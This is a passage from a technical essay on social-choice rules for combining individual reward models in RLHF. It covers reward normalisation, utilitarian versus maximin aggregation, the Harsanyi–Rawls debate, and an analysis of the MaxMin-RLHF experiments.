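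This seems at most a weak reason to prefer maximin when little is known about strength of preference. d'Aspremont and Gevers were sceptical of a similar argument, that leximin is less demanding because it needs less information. They thought this advantage was illusory once any comparisons between people were allowed. The argument looks even weaker in RLHF, because choices provide some information about gaps, under an assumption about noise, but none about levels.

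Arrow's impossibility result applies again if rewards can't be compared between people. Sen showed that this is true even if we know the size of the gaps between each person's own rewards. The Nash rule avoids the problem by giving zero a meaning, and Borda avoids it by letting the order of two responses depend on the other candidates.

### Ways to impose a common scale

Developers can normalise each person's rewards before combining them. Without information about how different people's reward scales compare, they must choose the normalisation by convention, and that choice determines who gets more weight.

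A common choice is to set each person's least favourite response at 0 and their favourite at 1. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) call averaging these rescaled rewards relative utilitarianism. The rescaling helps people who barely care, because it stretches their narrow range of rewards to match everyone else's. With only two candidate responses, everyone who has a preference gives one response a 1 and the other a 0, so the average becomes a majority vote. The students who need the Pell Grant would then lose again, because the size of their gain no longer counts.

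Equating people's best outcomes may also be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Daniel Hausman's objection about people whose tastes differ in cost. If one person is content with cheap food and another is satisfied only by caviar, it isn't obvious that they are equally well off when each gets their favourite.

Arrow had a different objection, that adding an option everyone considers worst can change which option wins. In the table of ten people, A still has the highest average, 0.795, after scaling to the 0-to-1 range. Now suppose developers sample a fifth response, some gibberish to which everyone gives a reward of 0. That reward becomes the new bottom of everyone's range, and B overtakes A by 0.844 to 0.835, although nobody has changed their mind about the other four responses. Averaging unscaled rewards avoids this problem, so this normalisation loses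 one of the main advantages of using amounts instead of ranks.

Standardising subtracts each person's mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. It also gives people who barely care as much say as people who care a lot, and it favours those who single out one response. With ten responses, a person who likes one and is indifferent between the other nine has a gap of 3.3 between liked and disliked responses, while someone who likes five and dislikes five has a gap of only 2. The 0-to-1 range would give both a gap of 1.

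A third option is to subtract each person's average reward under the starting model from their rewards, so that the numbers measure gains and losses from training. This sets a common zero but doesn't change the unit, so averaging still chooses the same response. Maximin's choice can change, because it now protects people whom the starting model already serves well and who therefore have the most to lose. If the starting model gives the four responses equally often, maximin chooses B instead of C. If it gives D 70% of the time and the others 10% each, maximin chooses A. The seven people who like D best lose 0.35 if the policy switches to C, and that loss now counts as the worst outcome, although they still get more reward from C than anyone else does.

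Wang and colleagues set the zero point of each reward with a reference response. They combine rewards for properties such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but the same method would work for different people's rewards. A response's score is the probability that it would beat the reference, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, so the unknown constant cancels. For harmlessness, the reference is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it is a reward that only about 15% of the starting model's responses exceed. If a stock refusal were the reference for people's rewards, anyone who hates refusals would appear satisfied with almost everything else, and a rule that protects the dissatisfied would give them little weight.

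If rewards are weighted sums of features, developers can also normalise the weights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), which averages stakeholders' preferences about who should receive donor hearts, scales each person's vector of weights to length one and mentions making the weights add up to one as an alternative. Someone who cares about only one feature gives it a weight of 1 under either method, but someone who cares equally about four features gives each a weight of 0.5 under the first method and 0.25 under the second.

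For the average, subtracting a baseline is the safest of these steps because it does not change the ranking. Maximin and the Nash rule need a zero point, and a developer who uses either should at least check whether another reasonable zero point changes the winner.

### Scoring each response or the whole policy

Even with perfectly comparable rewards, a developer can apply the rule at two points. Response-level aggregation combines people's rewards for each response and then trains the policy to achieve a high average score. Policy-level aggregation works out each person's average reward under the whole policy and then combines those averages. For a welfare function $W$ and a policy $\pi$, the two objectives are

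$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[W(r_1(x,y),\dots,r_n(x,y))\big] \quad\text{and}\quad W\big(V_1(\pi),\dots,V_n(\pi)\big), \qquad V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_i(x,y)\big].$$

Suppose two people value response X at 1 and 0, Y at 0 and 1, and Z at 0.4 and 0.4. Response-level maximin gives X and Y a score of 0 and Z a score of 0.4, so the best policy always answers Z. Under policy-level maximin, the best policy answers X half the time and Y half the time, which gives each person 0.5 on average. The Nash rule also favors Z at the response level and the even mix of X and Y at the policy level. The average gives the same objective at both levels, because the order of averaging over people and responses doesn't affect the result.

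Which objective is fairer depends on how people use the model. Under the mixed policy, each answer leaves one person with nothing. That may be acceptable if both people ask many questions, but it's harder to defend if each asks only once and the answer matters. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning with several objectives, similarly recommends the first objective when the result of a single run matters most and the second when a policy runs many times and its rewards accumulate.

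Policy-level aggregation also allows trade-offs between prompts. Recipes a person likes can make up for answers they dislike on every question about religion. Developers who want to protect someone on each topic would have to apply the rule separately to each topic.

The policy-level objective is harder to turn into a training signal, because how much a response is worth depends on what else the policy does. At any moment in training, the signal for a response is a weighted sum of people's rewards,

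$$s(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y), \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial W}{\partial V_i},$$

and the weights have to be updated as the policy changes. For the average, they are constant. For the Nash rule, they are proportional to $1/V_i$, so people who are doing badly count for more. For maximin, all the weight goes to whoever is currently worst off. If the policy in the example gives X 60% of the time and Y 40%, the second person is behind, and the signal consists of that person's rewards alone: 1 for Y, 0.4 for Z and 0 for X. Training then makes Y more common until the first person falls behind and the weight switches, so the policy should hover around an even mix.

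In return, policy-level maximin requires less comparability between people's rewards. If each person's rewards contain an unknown constant $C_i(x)$ on every prompt, response-level maximin can choose the wrong response on any prompt. At the policy level, each person's constants average over all prompts to a single unknown number, which is the same for every policy. Determining one number per person isn't easy, but it's much easier than determining one for each person on each prompt.

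Published methods use both. The formula that Conitzer and colleagues propose works at the response level, as does the reranking of candidate consensus statements in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) also merges estimated individual rewards into one reward, using a family of rules that ranges from the average to leximin.

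Zhong and colleagues aggregate at the policy level, applying the average, the minimum and the geometric mean to the parties' expected rewards. But for these rules they consider only deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt. With a single prompt, such a policy can't mix X and Y, so maximin would choose Z after all. If two equally common prompts both had these three responses, the policy could answer X to one and Y to the other.

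*Policy Aggregation* (2024) treats whole policies as the options and adapts ideas from voting theory to choose among them, instead of maximising a welfare function of people's rewards. Conitzer and colleagues also raise the possibility of choosing between probability distributions over responses. They point out that language models' answers are already partly random, and that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair because any one answer leaves something out.

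### Same ranking, different policy

A developer who applies the Nash rule at the response level can use the product of the rewards, their geometric mean or the logarithm of either as the training signal. These all rank responses in the same order but train different policies. Under a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, a response's probability grows with $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is the training signal, so the policy depends on the sizes of the gaps between signals as well as their order.

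For the four responses in the table, a starting model that gives each of them equally often and $\tau = 0.1$ would lead to these probabilities:

| Training signal | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the ten rewards | 25% | 27% | 24% | 24% |
| Geometric mean | 30% | 51% | 12% | 7% |
| Logarithm of the geometric mean | 28% | 65% | 5% | 2% |
| Logarithm of the product | 0.02% | 99.98% | 0% | 0% |

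Training on the plain product has almost no effect, because multiplying ten numbers below 1 gives products that differ by less than 0.01 between the responses. With the logarithm of the product, the policy answers B almost every time.

Rescaling $\tau$ can undo some of these differences. The logarithm of the product is ten times the logarithm of the geometric mean, and multiplying the signal by ten has the same effect as dividing $\tau$ by ten. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes more generally that, when rewards are linear in features, two sets of weights that differ only by a positive factor lead to the same family of policies as $\tau$ varies. The utilitarian sum and average also differ only by a factor of ten. With $\tau = 0.1$ for both, a policy trained on the average would give A about 1.5 times as often as D in the table, and one trained on the sum would give it about 45 times as often.

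However, no choice of $\tau$ makes the geometric mean and its logarithm equivalent. The logarithm stretches the gaps between low scores and compresses those between high ones. As any one person's reward approaches zero, the logarithm falls without limit, so the policy almost never gives that response. The geometric mean falls only to zero, which leaves the response some probability.

Wang and colleagues give an example of how much the shape of the signal can matter. Suppose one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, a difference in quality that few people would notice. With $\tau = 1$, training on the raw Bradley–Terry reward multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. Training on the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference multiplies it by only 1.01, although both signals rank the two responses in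 the same order.

They then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. Summing the logarithms gave better results than summing the raw rewards at every strength of the KL penalty they tried. Separate AI models judged the results, and the study combined two properties rather than many people's preferences. Still, if each term belonged to a person, the sum would be the logarithm of a product of probabilities, which is the Nash rule on a 0-to-1 scale. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) also reports that transforming each reward before summing produced better-aligned models, again with properties such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

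If, instead of training on the signal, the developer uses it to pick the best of several candidates, as in the study of consensus statements, only the order of the candidates' scores matters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for this reason that a reward model for choosing good responses needs to be right only up to an increasing transformation. The result of training with no KL penalty would also depend only on which response scores highest.

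This complicates experiments that compare rules. If researchers replace the average with the geometric mean and keep $\tau$ the same, they change both the ranking and the size of the gaps. The new policy may then differ from the old one mainly because it has moved further from the starting model. A fairer test would try several values of $\tau$ for each rule and compare policies that have moved equally far from that model.

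## The average of predicted rewards: the utilitarian rule

Under the utilitarian rule, raising one person's predicted reward by 0.1 adds $0.1/n$ to a response's score, whether that person started at 0.1 or at 0.8. In the table of ten people, moving from A to B lowers the predicted rewards of seven people by 0.15 each, or 1.05 in total, and raises those of the other three by 0.2 each, or 0.6 in total. The three started out much worse off, but the rule gives their gains no extra weight, so the score falls by $0.45/10 = 0.045$.

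### Who is in the average

Giving everyone the same weight doesn't settle how much influence each group has, because that also depends on who is in the sample. If group $g$ makes up a share $s_g$ of the sample and its members' average reward for $y$ is $\bar r_g(y)$, the rule gives

$$W_{\text{util}}(y) = \sum_g s_g\, \bar r_g(y).$$

When predicted rewards are averaged, a group with half its proper share of the sample has half its proper influence. Suppose the ten people came from a survey that reached people like the three only half as often as people like the seven. The population would then contain six people in the minority for every seven in the majority. Averaged over those 13 people, B scores 0.604 and A scores 0.592, so developers relying on the survey would choose the wrong response even if every prediction were perfect.

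Developers can weight each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, instead of resampling people to match the population. In the admissions example, low-income students are 30% of users but 5% of raters, so each low-income rater gets a weight of 6 and every other rater gets about 0.74. This works only for groups that developers recorded, and large weights on a few people make the average noisier.

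Raters have often been a convenience sample. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes InstructGPT's raters as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and reports that they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Some later projects recruited more deliberately. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), for example, drew 23,404 participants from 22 demographic groups in the UK and the US.

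Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how much the sample matters. They drew random groups of PRISM participants, let each group choose the language model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a worse model, and groups drawn only from men tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well. By the utilitarian rule's standard, groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose better models for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100 did, but their choices left non-white participants worse off.

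Reweighting can also change how a trained model behaves. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used the lottery method that selects members of citizens' assemblies to draw a panel of 145 PRISM raters that matched the US population on seven attributes. They trained Llama models on that panel's comparisons alone, and trained others on all the raters' comparisons, weighting each rater by their chance of selection. They then judged the models against 75 principles drawn up by a representative US panel. The models trained only on the 145 raters did best, and the weighted models beat the unweighted ones. All the models learned directly from pooled comparisons, so the experiment supports weighting raters but doesn't test an average of individual rewards.

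People who give more feedback can also get more weight. In a simulation by Zhong and colleagues, half of the 24 parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest, so a pooled reward model that counted every comparison equally gave those parties double weight. Sana and colleagues avoid this by dividing each rater's contribution by the number of comparisons that rater gave. Individual reward models also avoid it, as long as each person's predicted reward is counted once in the average.

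### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known formal argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered gambles, which lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. A policy is a gamble in this sense, because it gives each response with some probability. The theorem has three premises:

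- Each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility theory. This means that one can assign numbers to outcomes, called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.
- The collective ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the collective ranking puts them level.

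The conclusion is that the collective utility $V$ of any gamble $p$ must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities $u_i$, plus a constant:

$$V(p) = c + \sum_i w_i\, u_i(p).$$

By the third premise, two gambles that give each person the same expected utility must have the same collective utility, so $V$ can depend only on the list of individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between gambles $p$ and $q$, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values for $p$ and $q$, and by the second premise so is $V$. With any other odds, each is an average weighted by those odds. A function that always averages in this way has no curvature, so $V$ must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant. If the collective must also prefer a gamble that someone prefers and nobody opposes, every weight must be positive.

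In the earlier example, two people value response X at 1 and 0, Y at 0 and 1, and Z at 0.4 each. Maximin over individual responses chooses Z, but if these numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, both people prefer a coin toss between X and Y. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about how an AI should combine people's preferences, argues for a weighted sum on the grounds that any other rule may lead the AI to make this kind of choice, which is bad for everyone.

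Policy-level maximin avoids that mistake but violates the second premise. It ranks the coin toss above both X and Y, whereas expected utility theory never ranks a gamble above all of its possible outcomes. One could reasonably reject the premise instead, because the toss gives both people a chance and so seems fairer than choosing X, yet the average scores the two options equally. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* cites the economist Peter Diamond's 1967 comment on Harsanyi among the works that question whether expected utility theory should govern collective rankings.

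Someone who accepts all three premises still has to choose the weights, and equal weights mean nothing until people's utilities share a unit. Greaves accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Later versions reach equal weights by adding a condition that the rule treat people symmetrically, but the theorem itself is no reason to count a student and a paid contractor equally. Zhong and colleagues, who weight their parties equally, call this "a modeling and normative choice". The original theorem also assumes one fixed set of preferences, so the weights could change whenever the preferences did. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) proves a version in which preferences can vary.

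The longest-running dispute is about what the utilities measure. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. Their utility for B must then be halfway between their utilities for A and C. But perhaps B is nearly as good for them as A, and they enjoy taking risks. Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark therefore objected that Harsanyi had shown how to add up numbers that describe choices between gambles, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being.

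Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer by starting with an observer who already ranks risk-free outcomes by total well-being. They prove that if this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, the observer's measures of well-being must be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Greaves argues that the dispute is largely about words, because nobody before decision theory had said precisely what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice another, and Harsanyi's utilities are a legitimate way to make the idea precise.

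Neither answer is enough for RLHF, because reward models don't learn from choices between gambles. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if B's reward is halfway between those of A and C, the person picks A over B as often as B over C. They may still not be indifferent between B and a coin toss between A and C. *The Sign Estimator* cites Harsanyi to justify aiming for the average utility, but acknowledges in a footnote that the theorem uses utilities for gambles, while the paper uses utilities for definite outcomes. Developers could reduce this mismatch by asking some raters whether they would prefer B or the coin toss. They would still be measuring approval, which may differ from what is good for people. Kirk and colleagues give the example of participants who want humanlike chatbots despite evidence that these can do harm.

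The theorem is therefore a good argument for adding up the right numbers, but a much weaker one for adding up the outputs of current reward models.

### Equal totals, unequal shares

A more familiar objection is that the average ignores how rewards are distributed among people. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two rewards of 0.5, but many people would think the second outcome is better.

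Harsanyi's defenders reply that the individual utilities can already include diminishing returns. If an improvement matters more to someone who has little, it raises that person's utility more, so a plain sum will favour helping them. The forum post makes a similar reply, arguing that people value equality because they are averse to risk, and that their utilities already reflect that aversion.

The table shows how much this could matter. Suppose its numbers measured each response's usefulness, and each person's benefit grew with the square root of that usefulness. A would still have the highest average, but its lead over B would shrink from 0.045 to 0.003. With a cube root, B would win by 0.862 to 0.856.

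However, the curve has to describe how people actually benefit. Someone who bends it further because the worst-off deserve priority has adopted a different view, prioritarianism, and given up one of Harsanyi's premises. Under the utilitarian rule, a gain of 0.1 still counts equally whether it goes to someone whose true utility is 0.1 or someone whose true utility is 0.8, and egalitarians dispute this. The reply also doesn't cover inequality that builds up over many answers, which matters for a chatbot. An individual reward depends only on the current prompt and response, so it can't rise more steeply for someone who has already had a hundred bad answers.

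Developers could instead keep maximising the average but limit how badly anyone does. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) measure how much each person benefits from a model compared with choosing between two responses at random. When rewards are linear in features, a single vector summarises the model's effect on everyone, and the achievable vectors form a convex set. This makes the best average easy to find even with a limit on the harm to any person or group, though someone still has to decide where to set that limit.

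### When a minority wins or loses

The utilitarian rule can favour a minority that cares much more than the majority, as it does in the Pell Grant example. *The Sign Estimator* considers an option that 70% of people value at 1 and the other 30% value at $-M$, with an alternative that everyone values at 0. If $M = 5$, the option's average is $0.7 - 1.5 = -0.8$, so the rule rejects it, although a pooled reward model would favour it. The more a minority has at stake relative to the majority, the smaller the share of people it needs to change the result.

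A minority with ordinary stakes has no such protection. Suppose 70% of people value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other 30% value them the other way round. The averages are 0.7 and 0.3. If the same people disagree in the same way on every prompt, the rule selects the majority's response every time. Giving each group its preferred response in proportion to its size would lower the average from 0.7 to $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$, so it is worse under this rule. The KL penalty softens this only slightly. If the starting model gives both responses equally often and $\tau = 0.1$, the trained policy gives the minority's response about 2% of the time.

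This is less troubling when different people are in the minority on different prompts. The people most at risk are those who consistently differ from the rest, such as speakers of a minority dialect who want answers in it. Each loss may be small, but the calculation doesn't account for the same people losing repeatedly.

### Which prediction errors cancel

Individual predictions are often poor, but an advantage of the average is that their errors tend to cancel. Suppose each predicted reward has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The error in the average of $n$ predictions then has a standard deviation of $0.2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.02 for 100 people and about 0.006 for 1,000. Both are small compared with the gap of 0.045 between A and B, even though any one person's prediction could easily be wrong about which response they liked more.

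Errors that people share don't cancel in this way. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$0.2^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the standard deviation is 0.066 for 100 people and 0.064 for 1,000. Even a modest correlation leaves an error larger than the gap between A and B, and adding people barely reduces it.

Shared errors are likely when one model makes all the predictions. If it overrates long answers, it probably does so for everyone. It may also rely on a stereotype of a group and so make the same error for every member. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gives some evidence of this from simulated survey respondents. The persona description explained 19% of the variation in real people's answers, but about 70% of the variation in Gemini's simulated answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Simulated people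 with the same description therefore answered far more alike than real people do.

A model can miss individual differences and still give the correct average. If it predicts a group's true mean for every member, the errors cancel exactly. But if the predicted mean is wrong, simulating more members repeats the error, and policy training makes it worse by favouring responses whose predicted rewards are too high.

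Zhong and colleagues proved the same bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one, whether the goal is the average or the minimum. This result is compatible with the average's advantage because the bound covers the worst case. They evaluate each policy under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data, for all parties at once, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. Typical errors in an average may be much smaller than the bound.

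Developers would find a shared error by collecting new ratings from each group and comparing the group's mean rating with the model's prediction. This takes far fewer ratings than learning what each member wants, but they have to know which groups to check.

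## The lowest predicted reward: the maximin rule

In the table of ten people, replacing B with C would lower the predicted rewards of nine people. Seven would lose 0.25 each, two would lose 0.05 each, and the last person would gain 0.15. The average would fall from 0.655 to 0.485. Maximin still scores C higher, because the lowest reward rises from 0.30 to 0.45. The nine could lose more without changing this result, as long as they all stayed above 0.30.

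### Ties and leximin

Maximin ranks two responses equally when their lowest rewards are equal. If the tenth person valued B at 0.45 instead of 0.30, B and C would tie, even though nine people prefer B and the tenth would be indifferent.

Leximin refines the maximin rule to break such ties. It sorts each response's rewards from lowest to highest and picks the response with the higher reward at the first place where the two lists differ. B's list begins 0.45, 0.50 and C's begins 0.45, 0.45, so B wins.

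Training needs one number per response, and no formula can express leximin as a single number when rewards can take any value. Zhong and colleagues use a family of welfare functions that comes close:

$$W_\alpha(y) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(y)^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

The power mean with exponent $\alpha$ is the average when $\alpha = 1$. It approaches the geometric mean as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and the minimum as $\alpha$ falls towards $-\infty$. For any fixed list of responses with positive rewards, a sufficiently negative $\alpha$ gives the same order as leximin. Leximin's tie-breaking seldom matters in practice, because two predicted rewards are almost never exactly equal.

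### What Rawls proposed

John Rawls made the idea famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which includes the leximin version. In Shenoy and Martin's summary, society should first do as well as it can for the worst-off "representative man", then for the second worst-off, and so on up to the best-off. A representative man stands for a social position, such as that of unskilled workers, so Rawls was comparing groups rather than individuals.

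Rawls applied the principle to a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and its economic system. He measured how well off people are by their primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which people need whatever their goals are. A predicted reward instead estimates how much a person would approve of a chatbot's answer. A person who is hard to please has low predicted rewards, but Rawls's principle would give that person no priority if they had plenty of primary goods.

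### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's reply

Rawls and Harsanyi both asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it. Harsanyi thought they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise their expected utility. In the table, that means choosing A, with an expected reward of 0.70, over C, with 0.485. Rawls thought they had no basis for assigning probabilities and should choose the option with the best worst case, which is C. *The Harsanyi-Rawls debate*, a forum post, traces the two positions to rival principles for choosing under uncertainty. Harsanyi's rests on Laplace's principle, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one of them, and Rawls's rests on Wald's, which is maximin.

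Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In one of his examples, a New Yorker can take a dull job at home or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, which carries a tiny risk of death, so maximin recommends the dull job.

Harsanyi also objected that maximin, as a moral rule, discriminates against the legitimate needs of people who are better off. Suppose two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second is dying of cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Maximin gives the drug to the second patient because that patient is worse off.

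A year earlier, Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had distinguished maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. He called them "two very different things" and defended the standard with reasons that don't depend on the rule. This answers the flight example but not the one about patients. Rawls addressed cases like that one by limiting his criterion to large-scale institutions, and said it wasn't meant to tell a doctor how to treat patients.

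Rawls's defence doesn't cover applying maximin to individual responses in RLHF, because scoring one response to one prompt is a very small-scale decision. The defence has somewhat more force at the policy level, where a model that millions of people use may serve one group badly across thousands of exchanges.

Later writers have not settled the dispute. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi were modelling different moral ideals and that neither made a technical mistake about probability. Arrow questioned how Rawls got from the original choice situation to maximin. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* calls the result a standoff, because the argument for maximin isn't compelling but the sum of utilities is only one of many functions that morality might require us to maximise.

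Developers usually have some idea of how many people hold each view, so they can't justify maximin by saying they don't know the probabilities. They would have to argue that the worst-off person has a stronger claim than everyone else.

### How MaxMin-RLHF trains a policy

Chakraborty and colleagues apply maximin to groups and at the policy level. After sorting raters into groups and fitting a reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$, they look for the policy that achieves

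$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Training repeats the following steps.

1. The current policy generates responses to a set of prompts.
2. Each group's reward model scores all the responses, and the average score is that group's expected reward.
3. The algorithm picks the group with the lowest expected reward.
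4. It updates the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the KL penalty. The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that changes the policy in small steps.

The group with the lowest expected reward can change during training, as in the earlier example of two people and responses X, Y and Z. Until it changes, only the KL penalty keeps the policy from getting worse for the other groups.

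The third step compares reward levels, which people's choices leave undetermined. If one group's reward model happens to produce numbers two points lower than the others, the algorithm may train for that group from start to finish. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, warn that a reward that is always the lowest largely determines the policy. They therefore subtract a baseline from each reward:

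$$\tilde r_u(x,y) = r_u(x,y) - \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{r_u(x,y')/\tau}$$

Adding a constant to $r_u$ raises both terms equally, so the constant cancels out. After this step, one group's reward cannot be lower than another's for every response to a prompt.

They also proved that the resulting maximin policy has a simple form. If $\pi_u$ is the policy trained for group $u$ alone, the maximin policy gives each response a probability proportional to

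$$\prod_u \pi_u(y\mid x)^{\lambda_u},$$

where the weights $\lambda_u$ add up to one. This is also the best policy for an average of the groups' rewards with those weights. Policy-level maximin is therefore a weighted utilitarian rule in which the groups' rewards determine the weights. The weights are the ones that make the best achievable weighted average as low as possible, and a group that other groups' policies already serve well can have a weight of zero.

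### The lower bound for small, distinctive groups

Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a result about pooled training, which they call an impossibility result. It concerns a group's alignment gap, meaning the difference between the penalised reward it would get from a policy trained for it alone and what it gets from a policy trained on the pooled reward model. As published, the bound is

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\tau^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}.$$

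Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback, and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are. $D$ bounds the size of the feature vectors, $\lambda_\psi$ measures how well the features cover every direction, and $L$ is larger when some responses are very unlikely.

Two groups are enough to show the idea behind the proof. Suppose one group picks a response 20% of the time and the other picks it 80% of the time, so $\epsilon = 0.6$. If the first group supplies 10% of the feedback, the pooled choice rate is 74%, which is 54 points from that group's own rate. This distance is $\epsilon(1-\eta_u) = 0.6 \times 0.9$. If the group supplied half the feedback, the distance would be 30 points. A reward model that predicts the wrong choices for a group must have the wrong parameters for it, and a policy trained on those parameters loses some of the group's reward.

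The last step of the proof squares the error in the parameters, so it supports at most a bound with $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$ in place of $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$. The squared term is smaller, but it still grows as a group shrinks or becomes more distinctive.

The theorem is an argument against pooling but gives little support to maximin in particular. It compares the pooled policy with one made for a single group, which MaxMin-RLHF doesn't produce either. When two groups want incompatible things, any single policy serves at least one of them worse than a policy made for that group would.

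### The 2024 experiments and a 2025 comparison

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which they trained to write film reviews. The majority, which supplied 80% of the simulated feedback, preferred positive reviews, and the minority, which supplied the other 20%, preferred short ones. The policy trained on a pooled reward model wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. The MaxMin-RLHF policy wrote reviews that were positive and short.

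These preferences are compatible, since a short positive review satisfies everyone. The test therefore shows that the method can recover a preference that pooling misses, but it provides little evidence about what happens when helping the minority hurts the majority.

The second set of tests used Tulu2-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of opposed preferences. GPT-4 simulated the raters. For the first pair, the pooled reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70% at a ratio of 1:1 to 42% at 10:1. GPT-4 then compared each trained policy's answers to 50 prompts with the original model's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won by each group's standard. In the 10:1 row, the second group in each pair is the minority.

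| Training | Simple | Expert | Concise | Detailed | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

The largest difference is for the group that wanted answers only a PhD student could understand. MaxMin-RLHF won 60.00% of comparisons by that group's standard, against 51.97% for pooled training on equal groups (1:1) and 45.08% at 10:1. The paper describes learning the separate reward models from an even mix of raters, so the 1:1 row is the fairest comparison. MaxMin-RLHF is ahead of it in all six columns, but by less than three points in five. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about seven points.

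In the last pair, an answer can't be both friendlier and less friendly than another, so a judge who considered only friendliness would give win rates that add up to 100%. The MaxMin-RLHF rates add up to 113%, so GPT-4 must sometimes have preferred the same answer by both standards, probably because it was better in other ways. Part of the improvement may therefore be a general gain in quality.

Every baseline in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments used a pooled reward model, whereas MaxMin-RLHF learns separate reward models and applies maximin to them. It is therefore unclear how much each change contributed to the results. Another baseline, with a policy trained on the average of the same separate reward models, would have separated the two effects.

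*MPO* includes a comparison closer to this. Wang, Gui and colleagues trained versions of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to be helpful, harmless and humorous, then took the lowest of the three win rates against the original model. With a weak KL penalty, this was 44.6% for MaxMin-RLHF, 44.8% for an equally weighted average of the parameters of three single-purpose models, and 46.3% for their own method. With a stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1%, 50.0% and 53.1%. MaxMin-RLHF therefore did no better than equal weights on the measure it tries to maximise. The comparison involved three qualities rather than groups of people, and the methods learned from different reward data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rule either.

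According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, methods like MaxMin-RLHF make the combining rule more explicit, but some of this work is still in preprint and is not settled practice.

### Why the minimum finds prediction errors

Taking the minimum selects the most negative prediction errors, whereas averaging tends to cancel random errors. Suppose 1,000 people all have a true reward of 0.5 for a response, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest prediction will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations below the truth, at $0.5 - 0.65 = -0.15$. The rule then treats the person with that prediction as badly off, although everyone is equally satisfied.

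The lowest prediction tends to be a larger underestimate when rewards are predicted for more people. The lowest of ten predictions is typically 1.5 standard deviations too low, and the lowest of 100 is typically 2.5 too low.

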